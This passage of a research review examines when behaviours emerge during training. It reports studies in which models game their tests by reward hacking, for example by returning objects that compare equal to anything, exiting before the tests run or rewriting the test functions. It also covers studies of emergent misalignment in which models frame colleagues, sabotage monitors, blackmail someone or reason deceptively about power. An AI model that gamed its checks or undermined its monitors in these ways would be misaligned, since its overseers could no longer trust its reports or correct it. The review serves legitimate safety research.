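Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A model's chance of getting each part of an answer right may improve smoothly while an all-or-nothing score jumps, as Hong and Hong (2025) summarise the argument in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. When Schaeffer and colleagues used continuous scores, most of the curves became smooth, though they accepted that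 some jumps might be real.

Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on ten-token answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

This can make one behaviour seem to appear before another even when the model's accuracy per token improves at the same rate for both. If that accuracy rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% over 10,000 steps, one-token answers reach a 50% threshold at step 5,000 and ten-token answers at about step 9,330.

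The horizontal axis also affects how sudden a jump looks. Researchers usually plot grokking against the logarithm of the training step, which makes the rise in held-out accuracy look steep. In the run by Power and colleagues, the rise lasted from step 100,000 to nearly step 1,000,000, which was most of the run. On a linear axis, the network would seem to memorise instantly and then learn the rule slowly.

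Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, report a jump in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B. They measured how the internal representations of a text change from layer to layer at 19 checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, a statistic that separates trained from untrained networks went from almost zero to nearly its final value. They measured no checkpoints between those two, so the change could have taken ten steps or 200.

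Some jumps remain when the score is continuous. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability that Pythia models gave to the correct next token. It stayed very small until the onset, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability can also exaggerate a jump. If the log-odds of the correct token rose by one unit per checkpoint, its probability would stay near zero for a long time, then climb from 5% to 95% in about six checkpoints. But a rise that large between two neighbouring checkpoints would require a jump in the log-odds too.

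The stronger reply to Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't depend on the measurement scale. When the ability appeared, the attention heads that mattered most changed from attending almost evenly across the prompt to attending to particular tokens. Copying these new attention patterns into the previous checkpoint made it much better at the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. Hong and Hong found sudden changes in the vocabulary of a 3.6-million-parameter model that writes one character at a time. They argue that these changes are real because several continuous measures moved together, but one run of such a small model is weak evidence about larger ones.

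Even a real jump in a benchmark score may not reflect a jump in the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints of several models with about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Scores rose sharply after roughly 1 to 10 billion training tokens, levelled off until about 300 billion, and then rose sharply again. The researchers interpret the first rise as the models learning to follow the task's instructions, and the second as the models learning to solve the task. Since an answer counted only if it matched exactly, a model that had learned to reply with one of the options would score better without knowing any more. The models were still changing during the plateau, because their activations became less useful for predicting the brain activity of people watching films.

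### The same ability at different steps

If the loss alone set the order of appearance, two runs of the same recipe should produce the same order. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by having Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds of each. Models of the same size varied widely in when they learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, while some of the smaller models never did.

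An artificial task gives a cleaner test. Each example had 16 random input bits followed by 16 output bits, and each output was the parity of three input bits whose positions stayed fixed throughout training. Each output counted equally towards the loss and depended on the same number of bits, so there was no obvious reason for the model to learn one before another. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply, and each drop came from the model learning one output. The order and timing in which the model learned the outputs varied between seeds.

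Here the order in which outputs appear in any single run is not evidence of what the loss favoured. A researcher who trained one model and saw output 7 appear thousands of steps before output 12 could invent an explanation, but training with a second seed would probably refute it.

Baherwani and colleagues found that the main obstacle was learning which input bits to attend to. The model learned the task almost immediately when they nudged its attention towards the right bits. On another artificial task, the plateau grew in proportion to the sequence length, although the rule stayed the same. With 512 cells in each state, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. Nudging the attention reduced the plateau to about 100 steps at every sequence length. Changing the architecture can also change the onset. MLP-Mixer, which uses fixed learned connections between positions instead of attention, learned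 the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer.

Such jumps may not be visible in the total loss. Baherwani and colleagues favour an explanation by Michaud and colleagues, who propose that a language model learns many separate skills, each abruptly. If 10,000 skills each lower the loss by 0.0001 at different times, the total falls by 1 in what looks like a smooth curve.

### The order in which a circuit forms

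Some parts of a model can't work until others exist, which should produce an order that is less random. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models label sentences by following examples in the prompt. A prompt might label sentences about food "foo" and sentences of praise "bar", then give a new sentence for the model to label. The researchers traced three abilities through the published checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models:

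- copying a label that has already appeared more than once;
- withholding a label when none of the labels repeats, which suggests that the prompt may not contain a usable pattern;
- choosing the label whose example sentence belongs to the same class as the new one.

| Ability | First seen in OLMo 2 1B (training tokens) | First seen in OLMo 2 7B (training tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | 21 billion, the first checkpoint | 42 billion, the first checkpoint |
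| Withholding a label | between 315 and 839 billion | 42 billion, the first checkpoint |
| Choosing by class | never | by 630 billion |

Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit assembles in a fixed order, with copying first, then withholding, then choosing by class. The dependencies require this order, since a model can't hold back a copying mechanism it doesn't have.

However, neither model shows the whole order. Only the smaller one shows copying before withholding, and only the larger one shows withholding before choosing by class, so the full sequence assumes that the two models develop in the same way. Each point also rests on 30 prompts and a single training run. The change in the smaller model is large enough to be credible despite these limits. That model gave a label on 60% of prompts without a repeated label at one checkpoint and on 13% at the next.

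A prerequisite explains why an ability couldn't appear earlier, but not why it appeared at all. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial version of the task. In six runs, using the examples always gave the right answer, even when no label repeated. All six models learned to choose by class, but none developed the internal signal that makes larger models withhold a label when none repeats. Gao and Gao then made the correct label unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five new models learned the task, and those four developed the signal. The signal appeared only in runs where answering without a repeated label raised the loss. The OLMo 2 checkpoints couldn't have shown this, because they all came from training on the same kind of text.

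### Jumps in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, too, the strategy with the highest reward can appear last, after a series of jumps. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. Reaching the cheese in T steps earned γ^(T−1), with a discount rate γ below 1, so shorter routes earned more. In some games the cheese was always in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. They measured regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's average reward.

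Most agents moved through three strategies. They first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. They then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, they went straight to the cheese. Regret stayed nearly flat while an agent kept to one strategy and dropped quickly when it switched to the next.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of the solution's complexity, rose with each drop in regret. It measures how fast the set of nearby weights with almost the same regret shrinks as the allowed difference in regret gets smaller. A simple strategy has a low LLC because many settings of the weights produce it. Across 23 runs, the average LLC was about 31 for the random strategy, 107 for the corner strategy and 562 for going straight to the cheese.

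The theory behind this measure explains why a better strategy might have to wait. It describes an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings of the weights against n games of experience. The learner prefers the strategy with the lowest value of roughly

n × G + λ × ln n,

where G is the regret and λ the LLC. With little experience the complexity term matters most. A more complex strategy with lower regret takes over when n/ln n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in G. If each change of strategy lowered regret by 0.05, the change from random to corner (an LLC difference of 76) would come after about 14,600 games, and the change from corner to cheese (a difference of 455) would need about 105,000. The benefit would be the same and the wait about seven times as long.

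Elliott and colleagues proved the formula only for the idealised learner, and they leave open how that learner relates to ordinary training. In their experiments, however, ordinary training followed the predicted path from simple strategies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

The timing also varied between seeds and with the discount rate. With γ = 0.9, a 10-step route earns about 0.39 and a 20-step route 0.14. With γ = 0.99, they earn 0.91 and 0.83, so there is much less to gain from a shorter route. At higher discount rates, agents took longer to reach the corner strategy. With γ = 0.99, some went directly from the random strategy to the final one, so the corner strategy was not a necessary step, although it often came first.

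The most useful result for dating behaviours comes from games with the cheese in the corner, where heading for the corner and heading for the cheese are the same thing and both strategies have zero regret. Measured on those games alone, the LLC still rose from an average of 103 to 246 when agents changed from one strategy to the other. A behavioural test using only those games would have found no change, although the agents had learned to pursue something different. The LLC varied a good deal between runs, especially for the final strategy, so its value at one checkpoint wouldn't always identify the strategy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that internal and behavioural transitions need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt.

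### What pretraining order can't reveal

Most of the best evidence on phase transitions comes from supervised learning, where the model is trained on a single loss. A skill lowers the average loss by roughly the share of tokens on which it helps multiplied by how much it lowers the loss on those tokens. If copying helps on 5% of tokens and lowers their loss by 1, it lowers the average loss by 0.05. A skill that helps on one token in 100,000 and lowers its loss by 3 lowers the average by 0.00003. The model will probably learn copying first, though both skills lower the loss.

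The order in which behaviours appear during pretraining can provide evidence about how common a pattern is in the text, how hard it is to learn and which other abilities it needs. Order alone can't separate these explanations, since a rare pattern and a difficult one may appear equally late. It also can't show that different objectives drive early and late behaviours, because pretraining has only one objective. If a model learned to imitate polite writing before insults, this wouldn't show that pretraining favours politeness, since polite text might be more common or easier to predict.

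Timing doesn't show whether a late development is useful. In the two OLMo models that Xu studied, attention sinks, the heads that attend mostly to the first token, became widespread after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as induction heads did. They could be useful to the model or a side effect of other changes. Gao and Gao tested this in Qwen3-4B by removing what the heads could read from the first token at every layer, which made the model worse at choosing labels. Sinks do seem to help in that model, but the evidence comes from an intervention on the finished model, not from when the sinks appeared.

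Hidden training pressure is harder to infer in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In pretraining, every repeated phrase pushes the model towards copying, whether or not the model can copy yet. A reward can reinforce only what the model sometimes does, so a flat curve before reward hacking begins can mean either that the reward has been strengthening something the curve doesn't show, or that it hasn't yet had anything to strengthen. Searching the training rollouts for early successful hacks helps to tell these apart.

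## When one behaviour comes before another

Researchers call a behaviour a precursor if it appears before another one and may be needed for it. Suppose behaviour A passes its threshold before behaviour B in every run of a recipe. There are at least four explanations:

- B needs A. A model that can't predict what its tests check may be unable to cheat on them, for example. Preventing A would then prevent B or delay it.
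- A and B share a cause. The same updates teach both, but they teach A faster. Preventing A alone would leave B much as it was.
- B is a by-product of learning A. B earns no reward and doesn't help the model, but the updates that teach A also change B. Preventing A would prevent B, just as it would if B needed A, so researchers must also check whether B is rewarded or useful.
- A is easier to detect. Both begin together, but A is more common or its test is more sensitive. A better test for B would close the gap.

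The order fits all four. Telling them apart takes an experiment that changes A, the training signal or the test.

### Two candidate prerequisites in pretraining

Two pretraining experiments prevented A and got opposite results. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports one of them, on BERT, an early language model that learns to fill in hidden words. In all three seeds, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

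To find out whether the heads were necessary, the researchers retrained the model with an extra term in the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (total attention between grammatically linked words).

A positive λ penalises this attention. When the penalty was applied throughout training, the heads did not form and the jump in grammatical ability did not occur. So grammatical ability seemed to depend on the heads, although the penalty may also have blocked other uses of the same connections.

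Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link between induction heads and in-context learning, which appear together in ordinary training. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one model, they left out of the loss every token it could have predicted by copying (31.7% of the total), so learning to copy did little to reduce its loss. At step 5,000 that model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13% of the time, against 94% for the ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens, chosen at random, barely affected copying.

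The researchers then tested tasks whose answer was not in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. Both models began to manage such tasks at about the same point in training. At the end of training, average accuracy over 34 tasks was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the model that copied badly. When no example in the prompt shared the correct answer, the model that copied badly did better (22.1% against 15.1%).

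So this kind of in-context learning did not need the sudden formation of many induction heads. It might still need a little copying, since the training change weakened the heads but did not remove them all.

### What a coding model learns before it hacks

A model's understanding of its tests is also a plausible precursor to reward hacking, because it should make cheating on them easier. Beigi and colleagues call this understanding PRIME, short for proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation. They tracked it during RL training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on about 3,200 programming problems.

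The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program, and the gold reward was the share passed in a complete one. The incomplete program had three loopholes. A solution could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before the tests ran, or tamper with a file that controls how the test program works. The model's prompt contained only the problem statement.

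At each checkpoint, the researchers asked the model whether each of a fixed set of finished solutions solved the task, whether a limited test program would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two judge models scored the replies. Three abilities passed the onset threshold before hacking did:

| Ability or behaviour | Onset (step) |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 |
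| Predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it | 47 |
| Explaining how a wrong solution could pass | 103 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 |

The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests it peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12% as the share of hacked answers approached 65%.

The order of abilities in the table doesn't establish that each one makes the next possible, because the judges gave high marks for a clear, well-argued verdict on a solution whether or not the verdict was right. The researchers also classified the model's reasoning about a fixed set of hacks. At step 40, after the "judging" ability had passed its threshold, the model defended 82% of the hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 it defended 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. So the onset at step 27 shows when the model began to give firm opinions about correctness, but those opinions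 became accurate much later.

The gap between understanding and hacking may also be partly due to how each was detected. The researchers determined when the abilities appeared by asking the model direct questions, and when hacking appeared by looking at what the model did unprompted. In one example, the model returned an object that compares equal to anything at step 40, apparently believing that this solved the problem. At step 140 it used the same trick and wrote that the solution was wrong but that the tests would accept it.

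At least some hacking therefore came before the model could explain hacks. The reward for those early hacks could have taught the model both to keep hacking and to explain hacks.

Whatever its role, this understanding helped predict later hacking. The researchers measured how often the model's replies about known hacks scored highly on all three questions. They then took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and grouped them by this score and by the current hacking rate. Among checkpoints where the model hacked in fewer than 5% of answers, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. But this grouping doesn't hold the training step fixed, so a high score may partly reflect that a checkpoint came later in training.

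Understanding and hacking were also correlated across model sizes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with an understanding score of 0.10 and hacked in 8% of answers, while the 14-billion model reached 0.78 and 65%. This could mean that hacking needs understanding, or that larger models are better at both. Understanding isn't enough for frequent hacking, however. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score (0.82) in a comparison of seven- and eight-billion-parameter models, but it hacked in only 48% of answers, less often than the other instruction-tuned models.

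### Changing the reward after hacking began

Near step 180, when the model was hacking in about 40% of answers and its score was 0.74, Beigi and colleagues made copies of it and continued training them with different rewards. They didn't tell the model about the change.

- Three copies trained with two of the three loopholes closed. Within 60 steps, each was exploiting the open loophole in 49–61% of its answers.
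- One copy trained with all three loopholes closed. Its score stayed almost the same, at 0.73.
- One copy trained on the gold reward. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% in 20 steps and then to 3%, but the score stayed above 0.7.
- One copy received random rewards. Its score fell to about 0.15, the level of an honest model, and it hacked in 4–7% of answers.
- One copy trained on the gold reward for 80 steps and then on the original flawed reward. Hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

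The copies started with identical weights, so the differences between them come from the rewards, apart from sampling noise. These differences show that the flawed reward drove the hacking directly, which the order of onsets could not show. Someone who assumed that the reward drives whichever behaviour appears first would have picked judging correctness, which neither reward scores.

The gold reward branch also shows that a model can keep its understanding of exploits while hardly using it, so that understanding doesn't depend on continued hacking. The fall under random rewards is harder to interpret, because meaningless updates may damage many abilities at once.

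The toy model of RL from earlier offers a simpler explanation for the fast return of hacking than retained understanding of the loopholes. With two options and fixed rewards, a hack that starts at 3% reaches 25% about 7.5 times as fast as one that starts at 0.4%. The copy was still hacking in 3% of answers when the flawed reward returned. If the original model started out hacking in about 0.4% of answers, the difference in starting rates alone could account for the speed-up. A better test would use a model that understands the loopholes but has never been rewarded for using them.

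The copies can't show whether understanding was needed for the first hacks, because they all came from a model that was already hacking often. Only the original timeline covers the earlier period. It shows that the understanding could develop before the model was hacking in a quarter of its answers, but the model may still have learned it from rarer hacks.

The branches give some further evidence for the order. When only one loophole remained, the model's ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole did, in all three copies. Because the same order appeared after a deliberate change in the reward, a coincidence of learning speeds is less likely. The difference between prompted and unprompted measurements affects these leads too.

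The researchers also removed the directions in the model's activations that corresponded to the three abilities. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions, directions fitted to shuffled labels, or a direction for success at coding. The intervention did not simply make the model worse at programming, since accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%, compared with 44% when they removed the coding direction.

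Without these directions, however, the model also wrote fewer honest solutions that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete tests, and it failed more often. It became worse at passing the flawed tests without becoming more honest. This suggests that the understanding was instrumental, because removing it made the model's answers less likely to earn reward.

Intervening on a trained model can't show that it needed to understand the tests to learn to hack. Chen and colleagues make the same point about BERT, which is why they suppressed the heads throughout training. The equivalent here would be to suppress the model's understanding of the tests from the first step of RL and see whether hacking still arose.

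### Failed hacks before successful ones

Attempts to hack can also come before the model knows how. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, permission to rewrite the function that tested their code, but did not prompt them to do so. Each answer earned a reward of 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

From the first step, many answers rewrote the tests. Most of these hacks failed because the model wrote new tests that its own code couldn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, it went back to trying to solve the problems, but had little success because they were hard. It then returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that could not fail. This pattern appeared in both models with all five seeds.

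Hacking would first appear at step 0 on a chart of attempts but at about step 25 on a chart of successful hacks. Only successful hacks earned the reward for passing tests, so the early attempts came from habits the models had before RL. The reward then made attempts rarer until the models found a hack that worked.

In Wu and Tang's experiments, successful hacking seems to have followed the honest middle period because honest work was earning too little reward. When they limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, the honest period became shorter and successful hacking came sooner. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, though Llama did. Wu and Tang suggest that honest attempts may have taught the model what a passing answer looks like, and so prepared it to hack. But if the model had needed that practice, limiting the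 correct answers should have delayed hacking.

### Does learning to hack lead to wider misbehaviour?

Misbehaviour outside the training tasks is more likely to be a by-product, because the reward doesn't measure it. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding that reward hacking led to emergent misalignment, using four open models and the same three loopholes as the PRIME study.

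In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes but told the model not to use them. With these hints, all four models learned to hack under most settings. In other runs, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the loopholes, then did RL without hints. Both Olmo models learned to hack in these runs, but neither gpt-oss model did.

The researchers then put the models in unrelated scenarios. In one, a trading assistant could frame a colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to expand its use of AI. In another, the model could sabotage plans for a system that would monitor it. The table shows how often the models misbehaved, using runs with some of the highest misalignment for the prompted models.

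| Model | Source of the hacks | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 18% | 1% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 27% | 7% | 6.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Prompt | 4% | 18% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | Documents | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | Documents | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | Documents | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | Documents | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

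The overall score also includes two sets of questions with much lower rates. It equals the sum of the four rates divided by six, so it is lower than their average, and a high rate in one scenario is easy to miss. For the first Olmo 7B run, the four rates average 19%. The two seeds of that model, which used the same recipe, also differ by 26 points on framing a colleague.

Golechha and colleagues trained control models in the same way but with the loopholes closed, to separate the effect of hacking from that of RL. With the documents, Olmo 32B ended significantly more misaligned than its control. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, despite its higher rates, because its control also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Something other than hacking must have caused that drift, but comparing the hacking model only with its own starting point would have counted it as an effect of hacking.

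Some misalignment appeared before RL. After training on the documents alone, Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b were significantly more misaligned than their base models, while the two smaller models were not. gpt-oss-120b never learned to hack from the documents, so hacking can't have caused its rise in misalignment. Anyone who first tested the model after RL might have wrongly attributed this misalignment to RL.

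The Institute's experiments provide more evidence about these comparisons than about the order in which behaviours appear. The researchers tested every checkpoint for misalignment in only one run. For the other results, they chose a checkpoint just after hacking peaked.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tracked hacking and misalignment over time. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. Misalignment rose as hacking began. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to hack or, on average, in runs with the loopholes closed. It also stopped rising once nearly every answer was a hack, at least in the models that had first trained on documents. This levelling off is what one would expect if the updates that taught hacking had caused the misalignment, because updates shrink to almost nothing when all answers earn the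 same reward.

Jose and Stastny also added an inoculation prompt to the RL tasks, which stated that reward hacking was acceptable there. The models still learned to hack, but ended about as well aligned as models that never had. Hacking alone was therefore not enough to produce misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found no such benefit with Olmo 7B, whose misalignment in the two scenarios was highest under some of the inoculation prompts.

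A second attempt to change the meaning of hacking backfired. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But after RL it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. It was already somewhat more misaligned before RL, mainly in a scenario where it could blackmail someone.

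Models can also learn to hack without becoming severely misaligned, as the RL-only experiment mentioned in the first section showed. In that experiment, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 trained on varied coding tasks without documents or hints about the loopholes, and gpt-oss often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking. Both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring scenario both times. Telling the models partway through training that hacking was evil made no difference. Both models did become misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on harmful data, so they were capable of it.

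It is unclear why the results differ. Both studies that found misalignment gave the models descriptions of hacking, which may have led the models to treat hacking as a single trait of a bad character. A model that discovers many separate tricks on its own may learn only the tricks. No one has tested this by changing only the descriptions, and the studies also used different models, tasks and amounts of training.

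Misalignment can also track a precursor without being caused by it. In the PRIME study, the model's understanding of exploits explained 77% of the variation in misalignment across checkpoints. But both rose during training, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Understanding came about 40 steps before sustained hacking and about 45 steps before misalignment, so hacking and misalignment began at nearly the same time. We can't tell from the curves whether misalignment came from the understanding, from the hacking, or from the updates that taught both.

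### Narrow fine-tuning and malicious answers

Supervised fine-tuning can also produce emergent misalignment, and researchers have tracked its timing more closely there. *Emergent Misalignment*, which found that hallucination appeared before malicious answers, used six runs, with clean, mildly flawed and strongly flawed versions of a medical and a mathematical dataset. A judge scored hallucination and malice from 0 to 100 every two steps.

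In medicine, hallucination reportedly led malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. But in the same study, malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16, the seventh or eighth checkpoint. That is too early for a lead of 18 checkpoints, so the reported lead must use a different definition of onset. Hallucination did rise first, from step 2, and peaked near 95, while malice peaked near 40.

In mathematics, the hallucination score rose above 60 but the malice score stayed below 0.75. The researchers propose that in medicine, hallucination appeared before malice because a shared cause produced them at different speeds. They suggest that pretraining had already taught the model to make things up, so fine-tuning only had to weaken a restraint, whereas malicious answers required it to reverse safety training. They tested no interventions, so they could not tell whether suppressing hallucination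 would have prevented the malice.

How closely the test questions resemble the training data may matter more than any link between the two traits. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the distance between test questions and training data in the model's internal representations, before any fine-tuning. The closer a question was to the centre of the training data, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. If malice spreads during training from questions close to the data to more distant ones, answers to unrelated questions might become malicious later or not at all.

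*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that misalignment appeared later in learning the task with insecure code than with reckless medical advice. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two became significantly more misaligned than their copies in both seeds. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without a significant difference. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and they had learned only 38.6% of the task when misalignment appeared. Questions about harm are closer to bad medical advice than to insecure code.

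The 93% figure suggests that the model learns the task first and develops misalignment later as a by-product. However, 720 answers per model could be too few to detect a small rise in misalignment, so the true onset may be earlier. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as the loss on the narrow training data fell. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried produced a model that fitted the data equally well and was clearly better aligned. The task score can reach its ceiling while the loss is still falling, which may be the only reason misalignment seems to start late.

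The order also changed with the seed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* measured when models became less truthful on a standard set of questions, again after training on insecure code. One run of Llama 3.1 70B had learned 93% of the task before its truthfulness fell, while another had learned none of it. Two runs of the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 100% and 6%. The loss scored only the code, so the drop in truthfulness was a by-product, and in two of the four runs it appeared before the model had learned much of the task.

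The researchers describe two ways of learning that could produce this. In one, the model first learns the narrow task and later does something similar elsewhere. In the other, it learns a general tendency, such as deceiving, and writes insecure code as a special case of it. In that case, insecure code and untruthful answers share a cause, so stopping training early can't separate them.

A misalignment score of zero doesn't always mean that a by-product is absent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave many to two of the eight questions when the prompt included instructions for a coding assistant, like those in the first training set. The models behind the near-zero malice scores in mathematics and the RL-only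 results might also give misaligned answers to prompts that nobody tried.

Incidental features of the data can also change the timing. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but most of that speed came from differences in answer length. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

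### Links that appear only after further training

A training stage can link two behaviours without making either visible. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on documents about invented characters with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from having friends. After this training, the models still showed no sign of discouraging friendship.

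The researchers then fine-tuned the models on question-and-answer examples that showed only the duck-like style, and the models also began urging users to let their friendships fade. Across three characters and both models, the second habit rose from 0% to between 23% and 93% of answers. The same fine-tuning without the documents left it at 0%.

The fine-tuning examples only brought out a link that the documents had formed earlier. Someone comparing checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning might instead conclude that the examples had taught the second habit, because it appeared during that stage. For Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on similar but different habits, such as explaining science like Mickey Mouse, raised the second habit to no more than 10%, so further training in general was not enough.

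The same mechanism could explain why learning to hack makes some models misaligned. Pretraining text may already associate cheating with bad character, and RL would then bring out the association. Jose and Stastny have some evidence that this can happen with an association they created. They trained a model on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, then taught it to hack. Its answers to ethical questions became much more focused on consequences. Neither the documents alone nor teaching the original model to hack had this effect.

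These links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. No document mentioned both whisky and the duck-like style. After being fine-tuned on the style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers.

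## Behaviours that fade, reverse or go out of sight

After a behaviour appears, it may keep growing, level off, die out, or continue in a form the test no longer detects. Two researchers who test the same run a thousand steps apart can therefore reach opposite conclusions about what the training does.

### Three verdicts on one Olmo model

Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think on 76 scenarios from a debate about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with almost any goal will find it useful to avoid shutdown, gather resources and escape oversight. One might expect RL to bring out such strategies, because it rewards a model for succeeding instead of for imitating text. During Olmo 3's RL, a program checked answers, for instance by running code or comparing a mathematical result with the correct one. In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference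 that some influential sceptics plan to attend. It has to explain how it would handle them, including any steps that people might not notice straight away.

The table shows how often GPT-4o, the main judge, found power-seeking or deceptive reasoning in the answers.

| Checkpoint | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RL step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
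| RL step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| RL step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RL step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RL step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% |
| RL step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RL step 1375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| End of RL | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose from 25% in the SFT model to 46% at step 200, with 22 scenarios gaining the behaviour and six losing it. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. Someone who compared only these two checkpoints would reasonably conclude that RL makes a model more power-seeking, as instrumental convergence predicts. Comparing only the SFT model with the final one would have led to the opposite conclusion.

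Both would have missed the DPO stage, which produced 13 of the 21 points of increase. From the start of RL until step 450, every checkpoint except step 200 lies between 34% and 41%. The peak is a single checkpoint, only six answers above the DPO model. Part of its height is probably luck, since it is the highest of 15. Overall, preference training raised the rate, early RL left it roughly where it was, and later RL cut it by about two thirds.

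All of this depends on GPT-4o as the judge. The figures suggest that the second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, flagged almost nothing at any checkpoint, which may explain the low agreement at the peak better than those answers being the hardest to judge. The judges would then agree only on the answers that GPT-4o let pass, so their agreement would be about 100% minus GPT-4o's flag rate. It matches that exactly after SFT (25.0% flagged, 75.0% agreement) and at the end (11.8% flagged, 88.2% agreement), and at step 200 the agreement, 55.3%, is one answer away. The average difference between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's own average score both after SFT and at the end, as it would if Gemini had scored every answer zero.

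Either Gemini applied a far stricter standard or a fault in the scoring produced the zeros. Alparslan and colleagues cite the high agreement at the end as evidence for the fall, but agreement would have risen automatically as GPT-4o flagged fewer answers. They recommend checking a sample of answers against human labels, which would show whether the rise and fall happened.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the fall, if it is real, but tested none of them. A program that checks mathematics and code gives a model little incentive to gather resources or deceive anyone, so longer training may have narrowed its answers towards the kind of reasoning that passes the checks. RL may also mostly shift probability among answers that the model can already give, in which case it could have made power-seeking answers rarer while leaving the internal representations behind them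 intact. One of the six scenario categories concerns strategically appearing aligned, and a lower rate there could mean either that the model reasons this way less or that it expresses such reasoning less.

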